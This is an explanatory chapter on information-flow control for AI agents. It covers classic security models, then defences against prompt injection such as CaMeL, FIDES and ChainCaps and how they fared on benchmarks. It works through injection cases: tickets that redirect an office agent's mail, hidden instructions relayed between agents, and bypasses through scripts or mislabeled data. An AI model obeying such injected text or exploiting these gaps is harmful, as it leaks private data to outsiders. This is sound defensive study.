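The company also labels the sinks. The recipient field of send_mail accepts only trusted data. A colleague's inbox accepts private data, and an inbox outside the company accepts only public data.

The first session passes both checks because the colleague's address is trusted and the contract is going to an inbox that accepts private data. The second session fails both because the stranger's address is untrusted and the private contract is going to an inbox outside the company. The salary summary would also fail if its distribution list accepted only public data, because combining private salaries with public benchmarks gives a private result.

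Denning also shows that if each operation obeys the policy, any sequence of those operations does too. In the office agent's original leak, every call passed its own check, but the sequence caused harm. Labels prevent this because each piece of data carries the relevant part of its history into the next check. Denning knew that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that the general question about access rights is undecidable, and was looking for restrictions that would make security easy to decide.

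This version of the example assumes that software copies the address and the contract into the email while keeping their labels separate. That is hard to do when a language model writes the email.

### Secrecy rules and trust rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had already developed secrecy rules for military computers, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as the theory behind models like theirs. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, reduce the rules to two mottoes:

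- **Read down:** a process may read only from its own secrecy level or lower ones.
- **Write up:** a process may write only to its own secrecy level or higher ones.

The second rule exists because of Trojan horses, malicious programs that pose as useful ones. If a user with access to secrets runs one, it can read whatever the user can read, but the rule stops it from copying the secrets into a file that the program's author has permission to open. A hijacked agent is in much the same position. If the office agent runs at the private level, it can read tickets and contracts and write to colleagues, but it can't send mail outside the company.

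Kenneth Biba reversed the two rules to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data. Under his strict policy, a process may read only at its own level of trust or higher, and write only at its own level or lower. A trusted agent therefore can't read a stranger's ticket, and an agent that reads tickets can't change trusted records. Bell and LaPadula's rules would stop the contract from leaving, while Biba's would stop the ticket from influencing who receives the contract.

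Both rules need complete enforcement. Denning describes ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system that raised a process's level as it opened more sensitive files. It apparently still let a process with top-secret clearance write into an existing file at a lower level, so the process could leak everything it had read.

Some programs can't follow the rules. A file server, for example, has to read and write at every level. Bell and LaPadula's model exempts such "trusted processes", but Brackin and colleagues point out that the model gives no standard rules for how these processes should behave. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) considered it unnecessarily dangerous to leave any part of a system unrestricted, and proposed a property that covers the whole system, including the exempt parts.

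### Noninterference

One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Write wᵤ for what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with group H if

wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

for every sequence w and every user u in H.

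To apply this to the office agent, let G be the employees who store contracts on the company drive and H be the strangers who write in. Suppose we rerun a session without the commands that stored the contracts. If strangers then receive different mail, information about the contracts has reached them. This test catches the leak whether the agent copied a clause, paraphrased it or merely changed the tone of its mail, so nobody has to recognise the contract's words in the output.

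The same test works for trust if we swap the groups. We remove the strangers' tickets and check whether the contracts still go to the same recipients. One property therefore covers both secrecy and integrity.

Noninterference is hard to achieve because it must hold in every possible session. The log of one session can't establish it, since the test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Goguen and Meseguer also don't cover secrets that someone can infer from permitted information. If the company published each department's total pay, the total for a one-person department would reveal that person's salary.

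### Leaks through decisions

Copying labels along with data does not guarantee noninterference. Suppose the office agent ends its reply to a customer with "We will call on Monday" if the contract has a penalty clause, and "We will call on Tuesday" if it doesn't. Neither sentence contains text from the contract, but a reader who knows the pattern learns whether the clause exists.

Denning calls this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, where a program copies data or calculates something from it. A one-line program shows the difference:

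`if a = 0 then b := 0`

If b starts at 1, it ends at 0 exactly when a is 0. Someone who can see only b therefore learns whether a was 0, even when the program skips the assignment.

A tracker that watches a running program can deal with part of this. When the program enters a branch that depends on a private value, the tracker can mark everything the program changes there as private. Skipped assignments are harder, as Denning shows with an example from J. S. Fenton. The secret, a, is either true or false:

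1. Set b and c to false, and label both public.
2. If a is false, set c to true.
3. If c is false, set b to true.

| Secret value of a | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | c is still false and public | b becomes true and stays public |
| False | c becomes true and private | b is still false and public |

In both cases b ends up equal to a, but its label is public. When a is true, the tracker doesn't raise the label on c in step 2 because the program doesn't change c. When a is false, the tracker doesn't raise the label on b in step 3 because the program doesn't change b.

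In Denning's solution, a compiler reads both branches in advance and adds an instruction that makes c private after step 2, whether or not the program changed it. Fixed levels like Bell and LaPadula's avoid the problem by restricting where a process can write. A process that can read the secret may write only to places where the secret is allowed to go, so its decisions can't carry the secret anywhere else.

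Blocking an operation can also leak information. A program could deliberately break the policy whenever a secret value is 1, and its owner could read the secret from the log of blocked operations. Checking the whole program before it runs prevents this. Denning's model leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on the system's load. Marforio and colleagues built a similar channel between Android apps, using timing.

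A compiler can find skipped assignments because the program's code lists them. No such list exists for the actions a language model might have taken, so the cautious approach is to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read.

### When the labels spread too far

That assumption makes the policy much less precise. In the first session, the office agent reads both the ticket and the contract, so its context is labeled private and untrusted. Everything the model then writes gets the same label, including the colleague's address, even if the model copied it exactly from the employee's request. The recipient field accepts only trusted data, so the policy now blocks the first session as well as the second.

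At this point the flow policy has lost its advantage over a permission list, which was that it could separate the two sessions. It is still less restrictive than a ban on holding the three permissions together because, like the Chinese Wall policy, it depends on what the agent has read. An agent that has read only contracts can still mail them to colleagues.

This difficulty long predates language models. Denning describes Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, a 1974 design in which a process's label was the join of the labels of everything it had read, so the label could never fall. Under this rule, a long-running process tends to collect restrictions until it can send its output almost nowhere.

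Finer labels help if software can keep the pieces of data separate. For example, it could store the colleague's address outside the model's context and insert it into the recipient field without letting the model rewrite it. The address would then stay trusted, and the first session could go ahead. But the ticket might still influence which contract the model chooses, so the company would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

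### Following private data through Android apps

Android researchers showed in 2010 that tracking how data moves through apps could reveal things that permissions did not. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes a modified version of Android that follows private data through running apps. The system marks, or "taints", data from sources such as the GPS receiver and the address book, and copies the mark to whatever an app derives from that data. When an app sends marked data over the network, TaintDroid records the kind of data, the app and the destination.

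Each variable in an app has a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of private data. A value calculated from a location and a phone number has both bits set, a simple form of Denning's join.

TaintDroid tracks some data less precisely to save time. It gives each message between apps a single tag that combines the marks of everything inside, and the receiving app's system applies that tag to every value it reads from the message. One private item can therefore make a whole message look private. Earlier systems that tracked each processor instruction made programs 2 to 20 times slower, whereas TaintDroid added at most 32% to the running time of a demanding test and caused no noticeable delay in interactive apps.

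Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps that used location, camera or microphone data. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising servers, and seven collected the phone's identification number, in some cases with the phone number or the SIM card's serial number. In total, 20 of the 30 used private data in ways the researchers considered suspicious. In 2012, 20 of the original 30 apps still existed, and the researchers tested updated versions of them and found suspicious use in a similar proportion.

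A permission list could show that these apps had access to location and the internet, but not which ones sent locations to advertisers. TaintDroid could identify those apps, but a person still had to judge whether the user would have agreed to the sharing. TaintDroid reported leaks but did not block them.

TaintDroid can miss implicit flows, so an app's author could avoid detection by leaking data through the program's decisions instead of copying it directly. It also couldn't track machine code supplied by apps, so the researchers stopped apps from loading it. In mid-2010, this restriction affected fewer than 5% of the popular free apps they scanned.

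Tracking a running app reveals only what happens during that run. Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, in *FlowDroid*, took the other approach and analysed an app's code without running it. This can find leaks in features that a test never reaches, but it can also report paths that no real run would take. FlowDroid reduces such false alarms in several ways:

- It takes account of the order of statements, so it can recognise that an app has overwritten a private value before sending the variable.
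- It distinguishes the fields of a record, so a private phone number doesn't make the name stored beside it private.
- It models how Android starts, pauses and resumes an app, because an Android app has no single starting point from which to trace the code.

It can be hard to tell from code alone what an app does with data. Enck and colleagues note that many apps disguise their code, and that what happens to data often depends on settings and events while the app runs. Bhandari and colleagues warn that analysing one app at a time also misses collusion between apps. TaintDroid can follow data from one app to another because the marks it puts on data travel with the messages.

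*Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, compares taint tracking with a method with less overhead, which records the chain of apps behind each request. If an app without location permission asks a mapping app for the user's position, the chain includes both apps, so the location service refuses the request. But if the mapping app has already saved the position, it can answer without contacting the service. Taint tracking is more likely to catch this because the saved position keeps its mark. It also raises more false alarms, so a programmer has to approve the harmless flows.

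### Deciding what may leave

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised removal of a restriction on data. Any useful policy must allow some declassification. For example, a contract's expiry date comes from a private document, so an agent can't send the date to the customer who signed the contract unless the company makes an exception.

This exception requires a judgement, as permission review did, but about a much smaller question. The company has to decide whether one fact may go to one person, rather than whether an agent that reads contracts may send mail at all.

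The decision to release data must not depend on untrusted content. If a stranger writes "I signed this contract" in a ticket and the agent believes it, the stranger can trigger the exception. Software should instead compare the sender's verified address with the one in a trusted record. That record also needs protection from untrusted changes, or the stranger could first ask the agent to update the customer's address.

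Small releases can also add up. If the company lets outsiders ask yes-or-no questions about a contract, each answer reveals at most one bit, but twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to find an exact price in a wide range. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as what each answer reveals.

Declassification also fits awkwardly into Denning's order. Suppose the policy lets private data flow to a release program, and lets that program's output flow to customers. The order is transitive, so it would also allow private data to flow directly to customers. Goguen and Meseguer don't assume that flows are transitive, so their approach can permit the route through the release program and forbid the direct one. They list downgrading secret information among the policies they can express.

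### Connecting two secure systems

Some information-flow properties can fail when systems are connected, just as individually safe sets of permissions can become unsafe when combined. Daryl McCullough's well-known example is often summarized too simply, as a proof that noninterference fails when systems are connected.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs. For nondeterministic systems, such as agents whose models choose words partly at random, researchers proposed a looser property called deducibility security. A system has this property if a public observer can never use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of private inputs.

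Brackin, McCullough and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that each have this property. Each counts the private messages it sends and receives. At some point A sends a public "stop" signal and B receives one. Each system then publicly announces whether its count so far is odd or even.

Neither announcement alone reveals anything about the private inputs. Each system can send private messages at any time, so an odd count is possible after any number of inputs.

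Now connect them, so that A's private outputs go to B, B's go to A, and A's stop signal reaches B. Let s be the number of private messages between the systems, and let x and y be the numbers that reach A and B from outside. The counts are then

A: s + x and B: s + y.

If no private messages arrive from outside, the counts are equal and the announcements agree. So if one system announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one private message came from outside. This happens whenever x + y is odd. Extra messages between the systems no longer hide this, because each one adds to both counts. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can design systems that turn many small leaks into a large one.

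To fix this, McCullough proposed a stronger property called restrictiveness, which roughly requires that a private input not change any part of a system's state that affects its later public behaviour. B breaks this rule because a private message just before "stop" changes its announcement. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) argues for restrictiveness partly because connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so McCullough's example does not apply to them.

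*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) compares several other properties. Whether they still hold when systems are combined depends on how the systems are connected. In a cascade, one system passes its output to the next and gets nothing back, while feedback allows output to return to the system that sent it.

| Property | What it requires | Survives a cascade | Survives feedback |
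|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible private activity can occur alongside any possible public activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Removing all private inputs and outputs from a possible run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Any possible public activity can occur with any private inputs, though private outputs may differ | Yes | Not always |

These results apply when both systems have the same property. Zakinthinos and Lee likewise proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and they gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback.

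The properties that still hold under feedback have drawbacks. Separability doesn't let public events affect private ones, so a customer's ticket could never lead to a change in a private record. Noninference rules out some harmless systems that produce private output without private input, and it can still allow a private input to affect public output.

McLean adds that a secure design can become insecure when a programmer fills in its details. Suppose a design lets a system list public search results in any order. If every order is possible whatever the private data, an observer can learn nothing from the order. A programmer who sorts the results by a private score still follows the design, but the list now reveals how those scores rank the results.

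Two agents that answer each other's messages form a feedback loop. The company could check its support agent and its records agent separately, find that each satisfies generalised noninterference, and still have a leak once they start exchanging questions and answers. If the support agent passes requests to the records agent and never receives a reply, the pair forms a cascade, and the separate checks are enough to show that the pair also satisfies generalised noninterference.

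## How well do information-flow policies work in AI agents?

In published tests, information-flow policies stopped almost all prompt injections, including ones the model would have followed. But agents usually finished fewer tasks under these policies, because many useful tasks require reading untrusted text and acting on it. The protection also depends on correct labels, and it fails when data moves in ways the enforcing software can't detect.

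The main difficulty is that anything a language model writes may depend on anything in its context. Some designers give the whole context the strictest label of anything in it. Others keep labeled data out of the context and give the model only a placeholder, such as "contract_1", which ordinary software replaces with the real text when it runs a tool.

Marking the whole context is simple, but it quickly leaves an agent unable to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Without a policy, an agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks and 98.8% of the banking tasks. With its context marked and a policy enforced, it completed 20.0% of the Slack tasks and 37.5% of the banking tasks. The completion rate for travel tasks hardly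 fell, because the policy let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, hides the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to find out which customer sent the latest ticket and mail that customer's contract to a colleague, whose address the employee types in. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

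1. The planning model sees only the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls read_tickets and stores the ticket in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The program gives the ticket to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools, and asks for the customer's name. The interpreter records that the name came from the ticket.
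4. The program calls read_files with that name and stores the contract in another variable.
5. Before running send_mail, the interpreter checks the policy. The address came from the employee and the colleague may read contracts, so it sends the mail.

Each variable has tags that record where its contents came from and who may read them. When the program calculates one value from others, the interpreter can trace the result back to all of them.

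A malicious ticket can't add a step, because the program already exists when the interpreter opens the ticket. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong customer's name, and the colleague would then receive the wrong contract. If the program took the recipient's address from the ticket, the interpreter would detect where the address came from and block the mail or prompt the employee for confirmation. Willison's original proposal lacked this check, so an attacker could have redirected the mail by getting the quarantined model to return a false address.

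CaMeL is less suited to the request in the original leak, where the employee asked the agent to deal with the new tickets. The planning model has to choose the possible actions before anyone has read the tickets. Its program can branch, for example to handle invoice queries and cancellations differently, but a ticket can't trigger an action that isn't in the program.

### FIDES: hide only what would change the label

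FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Labels combine as in Denning's model. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

In FIDES, the agent starts with a trusted context and sees a tool result directly only if it wouldn't make the context's label stricter. FIDES stores any other result in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model extract information from it, or inspect it. Inspecting it makes the context's label stricter from then on.

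FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to an item from a fixed list. For example, the agent could learn whether an email contains a meeting request without seeing it. A policy may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a yes-or-no answer can hardly carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests.

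Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted may have influenced the decision to call the tool.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

If the office agent inspects the stranger's ticket and then tries to mail the contract to the stranger, the call breaks both rules. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) explains that in these benchmark tests, a tool that sends data out had to satisfy only one of them. This lets users send private data on purpose. It would also allow the salary summary if the agent kept the web page hidden, because the employee asked for the email and named the distribution list. Requiring tools to satisfy both rules would block the summary, but also many emails that employees meant to send.

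### ChainCaps: list where each piece of data may go

ChainCaps, the May 2026 system from Jiang and colleagues, is a proxy that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and inspects every call. It gives each piece of data a "budget", which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. If a tool t produces y from x₁ to xₖ, the budget of the result is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is a limit set for that tool's output. The result may therefore go only where every ingredient may go.

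The proxy can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so it also keeps a budget for the whole context and shrinks it as new data arrives. ChainCaps therefore marks the whole context, but with a list of destinations instead of a single level of secrecy.

Suppose the company lets text from tickets go to the employee's screen, to colleagues and to outsiders, but lets contracts go only to the screen and to colleagues. The original leak would then run as follows:

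| Call | Where the new data may go | Where anything in the context may go |
|---|---|---|
| read_tickets | Screen, colleagues, outsiders | Screen, colleagues, outsiders |
| read_files | Screen, colleagues | Screen, colleagues |
| send_mail to the stranger | (needs "outsiders") | The proxy blocks the call |

Summarising or translating the contract first doesn't let the agent send its contents anywhere new, because budgets only shrink. Jiang and colleagues prove that, unless someone authorises an exception, data can reach a destination only if every source that contributed to it had permission to go there from the start.

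ChainCaps allows mail to a colleague, so it can distinguish the good session from the bad one even though all the text shares one context. But the rule in this example checks where the contract goes, not who chose the destination, so a ticket could still cause the agent to mail a contract to the wrong colleague.

The rule can also block harmless mail. Once the contract is in the context, the agent can't email the customer to say that the ticket has arrived. The operator can issue a signed token that permits one particular release, or reset the context's budget between tasks. Resetting is safe only if the old text leaves the context too. With resets, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 20% of difficult but harmless tasks, down from 45%.

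### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor: check the tools, then the session

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, add a check before the agent starts. Tool developers or a security team label each tool with the most sensitive data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data out, and which parts of the network it may run in. When someone requests a set of tools, the Compositor works through these checks, among others:

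1. It takes the highest sensitivity among the tools as the level for the whole session.
2. In its default "clearance" mode, it rejects the set if any tool has a lower level. Its "taint" mode skips this check.
3. In both modes, it rejects a set that includes confidential or restricted data and a tool that sends data out.
4. It finds the network zones that all the tools share, and rejects the set if there are none.

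The zone check can fail for three tools even when every pair passes. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and the third in A and C, any two share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The Compositor looks up the sensitivity of each file or record the agent opens during the session. The session's sensitivity level can rise but never fall. If the agent opens something that must not leave the company and then calls a tool that sends data out, the Compositor ends the session.

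The Compositor would reject the office agent's tools at the start because the agent can both read confidential contracts and send mail. The employee therefore couldn't use it to mail a contract to a colleague either. In the researchers' catalogue of 32 tools, the email tool can't be combined with any other tool in either mode.

Schneider and colleagues illustrate the second phase with an agent that queries salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. But under their own rules, the first phase would already have blocked the combination of the database tool and the upload tool. Tracking during the session matters more when a tool labelled for public data accesses more sensitive data.

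### What the tests found

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 15 open-weight models | 16.7% and 0.14% | 59.4% and 24.9% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 and 0 attacks | 70–99% and 41–59%, depending on the setting |
| ChainCaps | 82 tasks, five models | 25–68% and 0–4.8% | 100% and 96–100% |
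| Compositor | Listing of tool combinations | Not tested | Not tested |

The CaMeL figures come from an independent rerun in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which used 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. But on eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a program that the interpreter could execute, and on one model 68% did.

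CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, partly because models had to repair faulty programs. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter or reword text. Models that write better code should fail fewer tasks. In one family of models, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew, but Xu and colleagues found no clear trend across all 15 models.

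FIDES stopped every real attack in its test, but it needed policy checks as well as hidden data. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could still choose to inspect a malicious text. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field used by any of the benchmark's attacks, which gave them an advantage a company would lack, since no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted.

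Many of the tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block. Several banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

To test ChainCaps, Jiang and colleagues wrote 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks and ran each one three times on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. ChainCaps did worst on Claude Sonnet 4, where about eight of 168 attack runs still succeeded, down from more than 110 without it. The proxy added only 0.13 milliseconds to a typical tool call. The high completion rate on harmless tasks is less reassuring, because there were few of them and ChainCaps wrongly blocked many more of the difficult ones.

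Schneider and colleagues counted how many combinations of their 16 tool policies the Compositor rejects. In clearance mode, it rejects 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of sets of three. In taint mode, it rejects 42.5% and 60.5%. These percentages measure how restrictive the Compositor is with these policies, but not how many attacks it would stop or how many of the rejected combinations were harmless.

### Newer systems try to recover the lost work

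Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to flow policies. A defended agent fails a task if the policy blocks any necessary step, whereas the undefended agent may do anything without asking. In practice, many products ask a person to approve every action with consequences. The researchers therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish safely without any approval, using the model o3-mini:

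| Agent | Tasks finished without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Marks its whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, tells the planning model the policy so that the model can avoid steps that would be blocked. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten.

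This reduces the number of prompts but makes each one more important, because a user who vouches for a malicious email releases everything in it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would catch such attacks, but testers in Anthropic's study let most dangerous commands through, which suggests otherwise.

Prudentia also stopped every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and needed no approvals. The tasks were unusually easy to protect because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post and never needed to read what strangers had written.

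Another way to save work is to help the agent continue after a block. *APPA* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded and that agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. Without policy enforcement, agents completed at least 90%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. In a separate test, removing the agent's recovery plans cut completion to 35.0%.

In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' system, the planning model fixes its list of actions before reading anything, and ordinary software checks that each recipient, amount or web address appears in the user's request. No model has to write a program or a policy. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, slightly more than CaMeL's 27.2% but far below the undefended agent's 50.2%.

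CapLite controls who receives a message but not what it contains. It would stop the contract from going to the stranger, but it would send the salary summary to any distribution list the employee had named.

### Why the scores don't give a ranking

These results can't show which system is best. ChainCaps was tested on attacks that its own developers wrote to test combinations of tools, while FIDES and CaMeL were tested on AgentDojo's attacks. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to the most capable ones of their time, and weak models lose more tasks whatever the defence. The systems also enforced different policies, so one might rightly block an email that another's policy allows.

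Jiang and colleagues compared ChainCaps with a simplified model of FIDES on the same recorded attacks. ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the GPT-5.1 recordings, and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.1%. The simplified model gives each value a single level of secrecy, but the real FIDES can record exactly who may read each value, which is much closer to a ChainCaps budget.

Few of the tests included attackers who knew how the defence worked. Costa and colleagues used one standard attack from AgentDojo. ChainCaps blocked all 14 attempts to get around its rules, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Xu and colleagues wrote two kinds of attack against CapLite's design, and all 272 attempts failed. In one of those tests, an attacker planted a record matching the user's description of what they wanted, and this succeeded against CaMeL in two of 104 attempts.

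Adaptive attackers are less of a threat to these systems than to a filter or a specially trained model, because persuasive wording can't change a rule that ordinary software enforces. They would have a better chance if they looked for data with the wrong label or a route that the system doesn't check.

### When agents hand work to other agents

One such route runs between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others, and protected each agent with CaMeL. The coordinator correctly treated a database's contents as untrusted, but then put a summary of them into a request to an agent that sends messages. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request, including an instruction an attacker had hidden in the database.

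The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the data stays untrusted when it arrives. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests ran without policies on where data may go, so they measure only whether attackers could change what the agents did. The 0.2-point difference between the two CaMeL setups suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploit the gap multi-CaMeL is meant to close, although the researchers' own attack did.

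When agents pass labels to each other correctly, strict labels spread through the group, which creates another problem. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with groups of agents that divide tasks of up to 20 tool calls among themselves. It measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

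Groups with a central coordinator did worst, because the coordinator relays every agent's data and takes on every label. Direct links between all the agents kept labels from spreading unnecessarily, but the number of links to monitor rises from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped.

Even with the best arrangement, many calls got the sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language model, and it counted every call with a sensitive label as a loss, although real policies would allow many of those calls.

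### What the labels miss

All four systems depend on someone describing the tools correctly. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of different quality for ChainCaps:

| Who wrote the tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor descriptions therefore made the system less safe and less useful. Who wrote the descriptions mattered more in this comparison than the choice of model did in the main test.

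A tool's documentation may be wrong too. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that is documented as only writing a file, but also sends the file's size to a service that collects usage statistics. A proxy can check the request to write the file, but it doesn't detect the message to the service. The researchers propose analysing the tool's code to list everything it can do, and wrapping each risky operation in its own small sandbox. They have tried this on one real MCP server.

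Running code hides data movement in the same way, because the proxy sees only the call that starts a script. Most of the attacks that got past ChainCaps used scripts, shell commands or hidden instructions. Stopping them requires limits at a lower level, such as a sandbox without network access.

FIDES and ChainCaps don't track implicit flows, such as what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues thought preventing these leaks would be too restrictive, because the agent could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading private data.

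Most of these systems also treat the user's request as trusted, so a rule about trusted actions would have allowed the harmful prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code. Only a rule about where credentials may be sent would have blocked it.

Some harms don't involve a forbidden flow. A malicious email can get a quarantined model to write an empty summary, which then goes to the right person. In one FIDES test, GPT-4o had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It decided that a large payment was suspicious without reading what the payment was for, and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the model broke no rule. An agent that deletes the only copy of a document may not break a rule either.

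Somebody also has to write the labels and keep them up to date. Schneider and colleagues suggest that each tool's developers describe their tool, because they know it best, but that a central security team define the levels, because developers have a motive to make their tool's policy too permissive. *SPA* (2026) points out that policies with detailed rules for each tool can express more than simple levels, but are only as reliable as each of those rules. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, and says he has trouble with them himself.

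### Checking possible flows in advance

Before an agent runs, a company can also use toxic flow analysis to check which flows the agent's tools make possible. This method falls between listing forbidden combinations and tracking data during the session. The checker labels each tool as a source of untrusted content, a source of private data or a sink. It then draws an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could influence a call to the second, and looks for sinks that both kinds of source can reach.

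In the office agent, arrows lead from read_tickets and read_files to send_mail, so the checker would report the danger before the first ticket arrived. But when all the tools share one context, the checker has to draw every possible arrow, which gives the same result as checking the session's pooled labels.

The method becomes more precise when some arrows can be ruled out. For example, if a separate agent reads the contracts and can return only an expiry date, no arrow carries contract text to send_mail. Zha and colleagues' scanner, SCAN-MCP, used a language model to decide which tools to connect.

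Checking in advance adds no delay while the agent works, and it can show which agents need tracking or narrower tools. But as with permission lists, it can't distinguish between two sessions that use the same tools, and the company has to repeat it whenever the tools change.
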